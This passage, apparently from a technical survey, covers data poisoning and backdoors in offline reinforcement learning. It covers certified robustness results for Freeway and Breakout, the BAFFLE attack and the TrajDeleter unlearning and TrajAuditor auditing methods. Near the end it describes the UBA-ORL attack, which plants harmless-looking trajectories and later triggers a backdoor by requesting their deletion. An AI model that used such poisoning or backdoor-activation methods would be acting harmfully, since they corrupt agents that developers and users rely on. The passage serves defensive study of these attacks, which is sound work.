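| Game and training method | Score without poisoning | Trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | no certificate |
| Freeway, medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
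| Freeway, high noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | no certificate |
| Breakout, medium noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout, high noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

At a similar score, the new method tolerates almost six times as many altered trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but hardly more in Breakout. The noise needed for the certificate also lowers the score even when there is no attack.

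The guarantee is much weaker when the attacker can pick individual transitions. Liu and colleagues report that, for the same guaranteed return, an attacker may alter about ten times as many transitions as trajectories. For Freeway, that would be about 700 of 2 million transitions, or 0.035%. BAFFLE alters 10%, far more than the guarantee covers.

The experiments cover DQN, C51 (a relative of DQN) and implicit Q-learning, which all learn values. Liu and colleagues did not certify a sequence model or a diffusion planner. The guarantee for the return doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it could apply to a Decision Transformer trained with the same kind of noise. But it would have to cover everything the user takes from the data, including the target return. If the user set the target to the highest return in the dataset, a single forged episode could change it completely.

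### Auditing and removing trajectories

If developers discover that certain trajectories are bad, the surest remedy is to delete them and train again from scratch. Unlearning methods try to achieve nearly the same result faster by adjusting the existing model. Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TrajDeleter*, developed one for offline reinforcement learning. It begins with a forgetting phase, which changes the policy $\pi'$ to maximise

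$$\mathbb{E}_{s \in D_m}\left[Q^{\pi'}(s, \pi'(s))\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s \in D_f}\left[Q^{\pi'}(s, \pi'(s))\right]$$

where $D_f$ contains the trajectories to forget, $D_m$ contains the remaining data and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The agent learns to act badly in states from the first group and well in states from the second. A further phase of training then brings its value estimates on the remaining data back towards the original ones.

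The developer needs the list of trajectories to forget, the remaining data, the trained agent and its value function. Decision Transformer has no value function, so the method doesn't apply to it directly.

Gong and colleagues built TrajAuditor to check whether the agent has forgotten a trajectory. It trains several copies of the original agent a little further on the full dataset, which ensures that every copy has learned from the trajectory. It then estimates the value of the action each copy would take at every state along the trajectory. If the values for the agent under test differ enough from those for the copies, the tool classifies the trajectory as forgotten. Its F1 score was 0.87 or 0.88 on each of the three robots. TrajAuditor took 97.8% less time than an older tool, ORL-Auditor, which trains its comparison agents from scratch.

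By this test, TrajDeleter removed 94.8% of the targeted trajectories on average, in about 1.5% of the time retraining would take. The agents' returns differed from those of retrained agents by 0.9% to 2.2%. However, the removal rate is partly to be expected, because TrajDeleter is designed to lower the same values that TrajAuditor compares.

When an agent unlearns a poisoned trajectory, the forgetting phase teaches it to act badly in the states that trajectory contains, even though an agent trained without the trajectory should still act well there. If a poisoned episode consists mostly of ordinary Hopper postures, only the training on the remaining data counteracts this effect.

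Auditing can't produce the list of bad trajectories either, because it can show that an agent learned from a particular trajectory but not whether that trajectory is genuine. A developer who accepts deletion requests without checking whether the trajectories are genuine could even activate a backdoor. In the UBA-ORL attack, the attacker does this by requesting the deletion of harmless-looking trajectories that they inserted themselves.
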